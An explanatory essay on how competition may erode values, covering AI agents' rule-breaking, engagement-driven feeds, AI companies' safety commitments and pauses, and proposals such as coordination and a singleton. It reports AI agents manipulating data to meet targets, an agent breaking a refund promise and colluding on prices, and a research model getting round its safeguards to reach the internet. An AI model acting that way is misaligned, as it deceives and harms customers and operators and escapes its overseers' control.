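Li and colleagues ran 12 models, most of them released in 2026, through two versions of each situation. In one version the instructions required the result, and in the other they only made clear that a good result mattered. Four AI judges scored the models' behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violation in 80 runs, while GPT-5.5 committed one in 21% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44% and Grok 4.20 in 63%. Nine of the 12 models broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs.

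A model can evidently learn a value without reliably acting on it. When Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own record, Grok 4.20 recognised 46 of its 49 violations as unethical, and most of the other models recognised more than 80% of theirs, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of the violations. The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. Agents preparing a paper for a journal manipulated data in two-thirds of runs, while agents doing almost the same analysis for a grant renewal did so in fewer than one in twenty.

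These situations are artificial, chosen because honesty and the target conflict, and no human checked the judges' scores. Li and colleagues say the results don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The test also has no rivals, but rivalry could make things worse. A hospital that saw only the number of invitations would prefer the agent that sent 55 to the one that sent 30, and a developer that wanted the hospital's business would have a reason to supply it. The hospital would change its mind if it discovered the invented results, so the effect of rivalry depends largely on how often customers check.

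If competition were steadily eroding these models' values, newer models should do worse than the ones they replaced. Li and colleagues tested nine such pairs, including these four.

| Model family | Older version | Violations | Newer version | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.5 | 1.3% | 4.7 | 0% |
| GPT | 5.1 | 6.3% | 5.5 | 21.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 | 55.6% | 3.1 | 43.8% |
| Grok | 4.1 | 40.0% | 4.20 | 62.8% |

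Violations fell in five of the nine families and rose in four. Only the increases for GPT and Grok were too large to be plausibly due to chance. These results don't show that models are generally getting worse, but they cover only a single step between versions, which is a very short period, and they don't explain why any model changed. Developers facing much the same market produced models with violation rates from zero to 63%, so competition still leaves them a lot of freedom.

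### When the agents have rivals

Good behaviour on one test doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs described a simulated vending-machine business run by Claude Opus 4.6, a version between the two in the table. The model had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. In a simulation with several competing machines, it persuaded the other AI agents to charge the same prices.

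Cooperation among AI agents need not be good for people. The agents cooperated by fixing prices, which let them escape a price war at their customers' expense, as human cartels do. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) connects El and Zou's results to earlier work by economists on AI agents that fix prices and divide up markets. However, the instructions in the vending-machine test practically invited ruthlessness, so the test shows what a model will do when its operator doesn't ask for restraint.

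Other experiments include a process closer to selection. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had groups of agents play a game in which each could give resources to another, and the recipient got double the amount given. After each generation, the richest half survived, and new agents could see the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Selection might be expected to favour stinginess, because an agent that gives nothing keeps more for itself, and populations of GPT-4o agents did become less generous. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous, partly because they learned to withhold gifts from agents that had been stingy to others.

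Those models are now old, and ten generations of a simple game are very different from an economy. The result still matters because competition under the same selection rule either reduced or increased the agents' generosity, depending on what they were like at the start.

### Feeds and flattery

Companies have been optimising for approval on a much larger scale than in any of these experiments. Social media feeds rank posts largely by engagement, meaning how likely people are to click, comment or share. Engagement is a proxy for what people value, and companies have several times found it a poor one.

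From 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like when it ranked posts. According to documents reported by the Washington Post in 2021, Facebook's researchers confirmed in 2019 that posts that attracted angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation or abuse. In September 2020 Facebook reduced the weight of the angry face to zero. People then saw less misinformation, and their activity on the site didn't fall. Facebook could have corrected the measure much earlier with little loss, and competition probably wasn't what stopped it.

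Giving up engagement ranking entirely seems harder. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) switched thousands of volunteers on Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). The volunteers spent much less time on the two services, and those on Instagram spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead. If only one company made this change, it would probably lose users to its rivals.

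The same experiment found hardly any effect on political attitudes. If engagement ranking does change what people care about, three months without it weren't enough to reverse the change. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), describes a more immediate harm, in which the feed serves people's existing values badly without changing them. In early 2023, the researchers asked 806 Twitter users to compare posts chosen by the site's algorithm with posts in time order. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the others. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political ones.

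On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it praise almost anything. Users posted examples online, including one in which it congratulated someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Trials with users had gone well before the release. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and relied on the trial results.

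The correction was fast because the flattery was crude enough for users to notice and mock. A subtler version might have lasted. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated flattering answers more highly and were keener to use the model again, even though such answers made them less willing to repair a quarrel. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less effusive model in August 2025, so many users complained that it brought the old one back for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. This suggests that a company can resist demand for flattery, but that doing so means withstanding pressure from its own customers as well as its competitors.

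### A promise that depended on rivals

Developers' own commitments are a more direct test, because companies sometimes explain why they change them. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before building more dangerous models. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer.

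At first the policy seemed to encourage companies to compete on safety. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that its own policy led it to develop better ways to stop its models from helping with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic introduced these safeguards in May 2025, at a cost it considered reasonable.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". TIME also reported that the company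 would still delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

This is about as clear an example as one could find of a company giving up a commitment and naming competition as a reason. The timing also fits the theory, since Anthropic kept the promise while that was manageable and dropped it before reaching the levels where it expected the safeguards to be very hard to provide alone.

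Anthropic also had reasons other than competition. It had found that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It also doubted that any single company could meet the strictest requirements, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that protecting a model from the most capable national spy agencies was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. A company with no rivals would still have faced that problem, although it could have waited for a solution.

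People disagree about whether the change shows weaker values or better judgement. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for it inside Anthropic, thinks that specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious public goals will work better. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far the company broke its promises. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because a company that had stopped caring about safety might publish the same policy as one that had sincerely concluded that pausing alone was useless. Either way, a promise gives much less protection if it holds only while rivals behave well.

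Other companies had already made similar changes. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, and its executives cited global competition for AI leadership. Two months later OpenAI revised its safety policy to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies adopt such clauses, one careless developer could lead all of them to loosen their rules.

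### Refusing a customer

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it kept another commitment despite considerable risk to its business. It wanted assurances that the US military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its work with the government and military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

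The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November 2026 that a federal court in California had found in August that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld another designation, made under a different law, and that ruling still stood when the firm wrote.

Anthropic had held to its limits for about nine months, and it still had a successful stock market debut in November. This is good evidence that a leading company can afford to refuse a powerful customer, but weaker evidence that refusing protects the value in question, since the Pentagon could turn to a competitor. OpenAI said that its agreement contained similar limits, but critics questioned how binding they were. If a less scrupulous supplier takes every contract that a careful company turns down, the careful company keeps its principles but loses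 influence over how the technology is used.

The pressure in this dispute came mainly from a government using its legal powers, although rivals made the threat more serious. Competition between countries gives governments a reason to apply such pressure. One dispute can't show whether companies would still resist after ten or twenty like it.

### Companies that slowed down

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the development of Astra, its next major model, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On August 18 it also paused some training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*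 (2026) linked the pause to that incident.

A month later a research model got round its safeguards and gained access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models from September 20 until October 1. It then made changes that outlasted the pause, such as cutting off live internet access during frontier training.

These pauses show that a company in a close race will sometimes stop, but not that it will accept a large loss. OpenAI had released Astra by September 11, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to act, because a model that breaks into other companies' computers could bring lawsuits and new regulation. The danger, like a plane crash, was sudden and easy to trace to the company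 responsible. The slow losses that worry Christiano and Dafoe would give a company much less reason to stop.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by one company would only change who was ahead, and that a real slowdown would require several leading companies, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Anthropic warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", as Quartz (2026) reported.

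Yet on November 30 Anthropic, acting on its own, postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, to protect them better against theft and improve their alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

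Anthropic's pause is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that a company will give up some of its lead for safety, because nothing had gone wrong. It came only nine months after Anthropic dropped its formal promise to pause, so the written commitment was a poor guide to what the company would do. Some critics weren't reassured. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions prominent safety researchers who had broken with the company, some of whom accused it of pushing the industry towards AI that improves itself.

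Despite the delay, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have thought that caution was good for business, or they may have been reacting to rumours, which Anthropic hadn't confirmed, that its AI had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. One day's price change isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can improve safety as well as weaken it. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few people have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that talented staff notice and care about, and the spread of safety policies after 2023 is consistent with it. But it depends on skilled people being scarce, and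 their bargaining power would weaken if AI did more of the research. Amodei also accepts that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real".

The delay resembles the cathedral in the earlier growth example. If Anthropic lost six weeks once and then advanced as fast as its rivals, it would stay six weeks behind. A second measure is more like the long holidays, because the loss recurs with every model. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on improving later ones. A company that trained such a model every four months would wait about six weeks a year. It would lose less than six weeks of progress, because its researchers could still use the previous model, but the loss would grow if each new model sped up research by more than the last.

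Anthropic is prepared to try waiting 14 days on its own before it uses a significantly more powerful model to build the next one, and it calls even this an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. If a company had a new model every four months, 90-day waits would take up about nine months of the year.

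## Can erosion be prevented, and at what cost?

A law could stop American AI companies from skipping a 90-day wait to get ahead of one another, but it wouldn't bind a company in China. Bostrom thinks any local attempt to protect what people value runs into this problem. A country can ban or tax whatever is crowding out the things its citizens love, but unless the policy also makes the country more productive, rivals without it will pull ahead. A government that foresaw this might drop the policy before the country had lost any ground.

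### Three ways to stop the pressure

Assadi argues that only three things could free humanity from competitive pressure. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. Without one, the leading powers could agree to give up those practices. Failing that, defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its rivals and survive.

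No state has ruled the whole world, but the largest human groups have grown from small bands to superpowers, and the trend might continue. Today's global bodies have little power to enforce their rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and can withhold that help from a country that seeks a bomb, but it can't force a country to comply.

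Conquest is another route to world government. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could raise China's or the United States' share from about 15% to 95%. That wouldn't happen if several countries sped up together. Even then, wealth may not be enough for conquest, since nuclear weapons give North Korea far more influence than its small economy alone would.

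Groups can also coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They policed the system themselves. Countries did something similar when they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

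The sea was once a defence for the foragers of the Andaman Islands, because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Assadi notes that, in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will permanently separate groups of galaxies, which might protect whoever lives there in the same way. People willing to wait could compete hard until then and enjoy what they valued afterwards, much as Shulman's Eudaimonians planned to.

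### How likely is it that all three are missing?

If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these conditions, its probability can't be lower than the chance that all three are absent. Assadi writes this as a product:

$$P(E) \ge P(\text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } W \text{ or } C)$$

Here $E$ is an evolutionary future, $W$ is a world government, $C$ is strong coordination among many powers and $D$ is a strong advantage for defence. The vertical bar means "given that". If each of the three chances is one half, the bound is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

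Those figures are only an illustration, and Assadi doesn't argue for any particular ones. The formula is useful because it shows how much confidence it takes to dismiss the danger. To get the bound below 1% with three equal chances, someone would have to be at least 78% sure at every step that the condition would hold. The formula leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. If that chance is 20%, the bound falls from 12.5% to 10%.

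The second and third probabilities must be conditional on the earlier failures. For example, countries that couldn't form a world government might also be bad at keeping treaties. If that raises the chance of no coordination from 50% to 70%, the bound rises to 17.5%.

The weakest premise is that nothing else would be enough to prevent an evolutionary future. People with good values might copy the winning strategy, or competition might happen to reward what people care about. Selection might also be too weak to matter, for example if enough people move between ways of life in both directions. Assadi's third condition covers such copying only if people can defend what they win. If there is a 30% chance that something else would prevent an evolutionary future when all three conditions are absent, the 12.5% figure falls to just under 9%.

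There are also reasons to put the probability higher. The three conditions only make it possible for people to choose their future. A world government might choose badly or collapse, and even if it lasted a million years, that would be a tiny part of the time Earth can still support life.

### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom considers two ways to protect "eudaemonic" agents, who care about things like art, love and play as well as fitness. The first is to stop their purely competitive rivals from appearing. Digital minds could check their copies for errors, but minds also change as they learn, grow and combine with others. Preventing every unwanted change might require a ban on experiments and self-improvement, which would create what Bostrom calls a "fossilized world". It is also too late to stop such rivals from appearing, because some people alive today would gladly give up leisure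 to make more copies of themselves, and there is no ethical way to make them disappear.

The other way is to change what succeeds in competition. Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to bans, because they let society keep using efficient but mindless systems where those systems help most. In the earlier growth example, two groups start with equal wealth, and one group's wealth grows at 5% a year while the other's grows at 4%. If a government takes 0.5% of the faster group's wealth each year and gives it to the slower group, which saves it, both groups grow at 4.5% and each keeps half the total wealth.

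A neighbouring country where everyone reinvests everything still grows at 5%, so the country with the tax sees its wealth relative to that neighbour halve about every 145 years. A singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, has no neighbours, so it could keep the tax forever.

People who value art and leisure might seem able to pay for these themselves, without any help from a singleton. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt:

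- More productive rivals could rob them, either by force or by persuading governments to pass unfair laws.
- Their own values could change over time, and unless as many people converted in the other direction, their numbers would shrink.
- Each of them might leave it to the others to pay. Suppose a million people would each give $50 to keep playful, conscious minds in the distant future, provided everyone else gave too. One person's $50 makes almost no difference, so they all keep their money and the minds disappear.

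These reasons don't prove that such agents would die out. Bostrom points out that those who love art need not all be on the same side in a war over resources. Some might join the winning alliance, and they would be safe from then on if its members could bind themselves permanently. But that alliance would be a kind of singleton, and creating it would have taken a war.

Bostrom's singleton could be a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, an extremely powerful AI or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced, so it overlaps with Assadi's first two conditions. The main difference is that Bostrom gives little weight to defence, which might allow people to keep what they value without anyone controlling the whole world. His conclusion also depends on competition leading to a terrible outcome by default, which he doesn't claim to know.

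### Could AI hold values in place?

A singleton could still drift from its founders' values as its leaders died and their successors changed the rules. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could prevent this. AI systems would record the founders' values in detail, apply them to new situations and enforce the results. They thought such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's military and economic power supported it.

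Assadi draws on their work to explain why AI might succeed where books and constitutions have failed. Writing loses some of what the writer meant, and people die and leave decisions to successors who disagree with them. An AI system needn't age, and it could explain what its founders wanted in circumstances they never imagined. If its goals began to drift, someone could restore an earlier version.

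Error correction makes the storage part easy. Suppose each bit in each copy of a record has a 1% chance of flipping each year, and computers compare the copies once a year and restore the majority value. With three copies, the chance that most of them have the wrong value for a given bit is about 1 in 3,400 a year. With nine copies, it is about 1 in 80 million.

Preserving what a record means is harder than preserving the record itself. A perfect record of today's property law wouldn't settle what happens to a person's house after they make a thousand copies of themselves. If the AI misunderstood its founders from the start, error correction would preserve the misunderstanding. The argument also depends on developers being able to give AI systems goals reliably, but today's agents often break rules that they can recognise when asked.

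The most important change might be in enforcement. Soldiers and police sometimes refuse orders, and rulers have had to worry about that. AI systems that never refused could protect a dictator from every future coup as effectively as they could protect a constitution.

Distance makes enforcement harder once people settle other stars. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could build into every colonist a desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on. It could delay sending anyone far away until it knew how to do this reliably.

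### Agreements that rivals could trust

Several powers could coordinate without any of them ruling the rest, but coordination often fails even when all of them would gain from it. Assadi follows the political scientist James Fearon in treating war as the model case. Suppose two countries both want territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If they agree that the stronger one has a 60% chance of winning, it can expect 50 from fighting and its rival can expect 30. Any split that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than war.

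Now suppose the stronger country thinks its chance is 80%, while its rival thinks it is 50%. The stronger country will insist on at least 70 and its rival on at least 40, so no deal can satisfy both. Better information could bring their estimates together, but countries have reasons to hide it. The United States can't easily prove that its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack without helping an enemy plan one. New forms of cryptography might let a country prove one fact while revealing nothing else.

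A country can know the facts and still break its word. The stronger country could accept 60, use it to become stronger still, and then demand the rest. One proposal, originally for climate treaties, is to make each country deposit a large sum that it loses if it cheats. This would have helped on Alexander's lake, where a farm might go bankrupt before it paid a large enough fine. But countries would need to trust whoever held the money, and a country that expected to dominate the world by cheating would be willing to lose its deposit.

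Rivals might instead work together to build machines that enforce their treaties, machines Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman call "treaty bots". Assadi doubts each side could be sure the other hadn't tampered with them. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software that appeared to inspect nuclear warheads honestly but secretly helped a country cheat. The winning program could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could have got credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

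Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve this by showing each other their code. Assadi replies that if those systems resemble today's, they may find their own workings about as hard to understand as people find their own brains.

Checks on AI training could help without being perfect. If inspectors usually found a secret training run within a month, a cheater would gain a lead of about a month, which a rival might accept, but few governments would risk an agreement if detection took a year. Better checks only help countries that would rather stop together than race, though. A government that expects to win the race has much less reason to sign, however good the inspectors are.

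### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, discussed AI at several meetings in 2026, but without much trust. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* gathered specialists' views on the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for dialogue. Before the next summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared falling behind. They still expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI.

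When President Xi visited Washington in September, he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The official Chinese list of results, in People's Daily Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It mentions neither inspections nor limits on AI development. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

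Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that the agreement covered "any military decisions", and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second, narrower version might still allow an AI system to choose targets once the operation had begun.

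According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Bessent said competition between the countries wouldn't affect it. In the same interview, he said American AI companies had to keep their lead. His government had just tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

So far China and the United States have mainly agreed on ways to avoid accidents, which neither wants, and neither has accepted a limit that would clearly slow its AI development. The September summit brought "no major breakthroughs", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating. Small steps have led to larger ones before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine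 years before they first limited their long-range nuclear missiles, but a similar delay could be far too long at the current pace of AI.

### What control could cost

A power strong enough to stop competition everywhere might also be too strong for anyone to remove. Assadi cites Bryan Caplan's argument that a totalitarian world state could last far longer than earlier tyrannies. Its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with or escape to. Its rulers could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind a rival. They might prefer stagnation, because blocking all change is easier than working out which changes threaten them.

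The probability formula gives a rough idea of when this risk would be worth taking. Suppose a campaign raised the chance of a world government from 50% to 60%, and the other two figures stayed at one half. The bound would fall by only 2.5 percentage points, from 12.5% to 10%, because in three cases out of four coordination or defence would have prevented erosion anyway. If a world government created by the campaign had more than a one-in-four chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, the campaign would be more likely to cause tyranny than to prevent erosion. It could still be worthwhile if erosion were much worse than tyranny, though that condition would be hard to meet.

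Even a well-meaning singleton could make today's moral mistakes permanent. If the leading powers of 1700 had been able to lock in their values, they might have preserved slavery indefinitely, along with beliefs about women and religion that few people now defend. People today presumably have moral blind spots too. A singleton could allow for this by protecting people's ability to argue and change their minds. But it would then have to decide which changes came from good arguments and which from competitive pressure, and reasonable people already disagree about that.

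Hanson opposes this kind of control partly because he thinks large systems decay. Organisms, legal systems, software and companies all seem to work less well as they age. Competition replaces the old ones, but nothing would replace a world government that had become rigid and incompetent. A single world order would probably also reduce the variety that Hanson thinks cultural progress depends on. A world government might avoid this decay by letting cities and regions experiment, but its leaders would have to tolerate some experiments that embarrassed them.

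Preventing erosion could harm new kinds of minds most. Among other measures, Bostrom suggests that a singleton might restrict what non-eudaemonic agents can own and forbid the creation of the most dangerous types. These rules sound reasonable if the agents feel nothing, but nobody knows how to tell which artificial minds are conscious, so the rules might deny property or even existence to beings who matter. For example, a cautious world government might never allow Hanson's ems to exist, even though they would enjoy their lives.

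Joe Carlsmith takes these dangers seriously and still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of control over competition, at least against locust-like values. This might mean banning the creation of agents who want only growth, or limiting reproduction, weapons and the settlement of space. Such control reminds him of the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He also isn't sure that control is possible, because selection happens at so many levels. Officials in a world government would still compete for promotion, and the most power-hungry might rise.

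The amount of control Carlsmith's view would require depends on how many kinds of values have an unfair advantage. If only locusts do, a ban on creating them might be enough, and everyone else could live as they liked. But a government would have to interfere much more widely if honesty, caution and concern for the weak are all serious handicaps.

### Meeting others who never held back

A peaceful world might eventually meet another civilisation that had never restrained itself. The problem of competition would then start again, a point Assadi credits to Finnveden. When a listener raised this with Carlsmith, he accepted that people would probably lose to a fully developed civilisation of power-seekers, or get stuck in a wasteful arms race with it. But he suspects life is so rare that no other civilisation is close enough to meet.

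A civilisation could also restrain internal competition without becoming weak against outside rivals. A singleton could tax its fastest-growing groups and still send out probes at nearly full speed. By Shulman's reasoning, it might lose very little territory by doing this. It could lose much more if it spent centuries deciding what it valued while a nearby rival began expanding.

Stagnation would be more serious, because a world that had stopped inventing things for lack of competitors would be badly prepared when one appeared. Even a well-prepared world might have no defence against a group willing to set off a physical catastrophe that spread at nearly the speed of light.

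### Smaller steps

Governments can also try to slow erosion without a singleton, for example by sharing wealth to protect slack. But Bostrom warns that a government that guaranteed every upload an income would soon go bankrupt if it let uploads copy themselves freely. A limit that kept the number of uploads from growing faster than the economy would preserve the income, as long as uploads couldn't make their copies abroad. Preventing that would require an international agreement, but it would only need to cover copying.

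Keeping power dispersed reduces the risk of tyranny, but it also means more parties must agree before anyone can stop a race. A possible compromise is a world confederation that bans a few dangerous practices and leaves everything else to its members. The American states formed a confederation from 1781 to 1789, sharing a Congress under the Articles of Confederation, and Assadi isn't sure whether to call them one state or many. Congress couldn't make the states pay taxes, and they replaced the confederation with a stronger government. A world confederation might likewise be too weak to do its job, or it might gradually turn into the world government its members had wanted to avoid.

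Better measurement restricts freedom much less. Independent tests of AI systems could expose harms that customers can't see, much as repeating studies exposed unreliable findings in science. A government can require such tests at home, and inspectors could later use them to check compliance with a treaty. The tests won't help against competitors who already know what they are destroying and don't care.

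These steps could also delay the erosion. If they cut the growth gap in the earlier example from one percentage point to half a point, the slower group would take about 145 years to lose half its relative wealth instead of 72. Assadi thinks coordination may be a more promising aim than world government, but also warns against expecting too much from any plan. The more strongly someone believes that competition shapes history, the more reason they have to doubt that their own efforts will change it.
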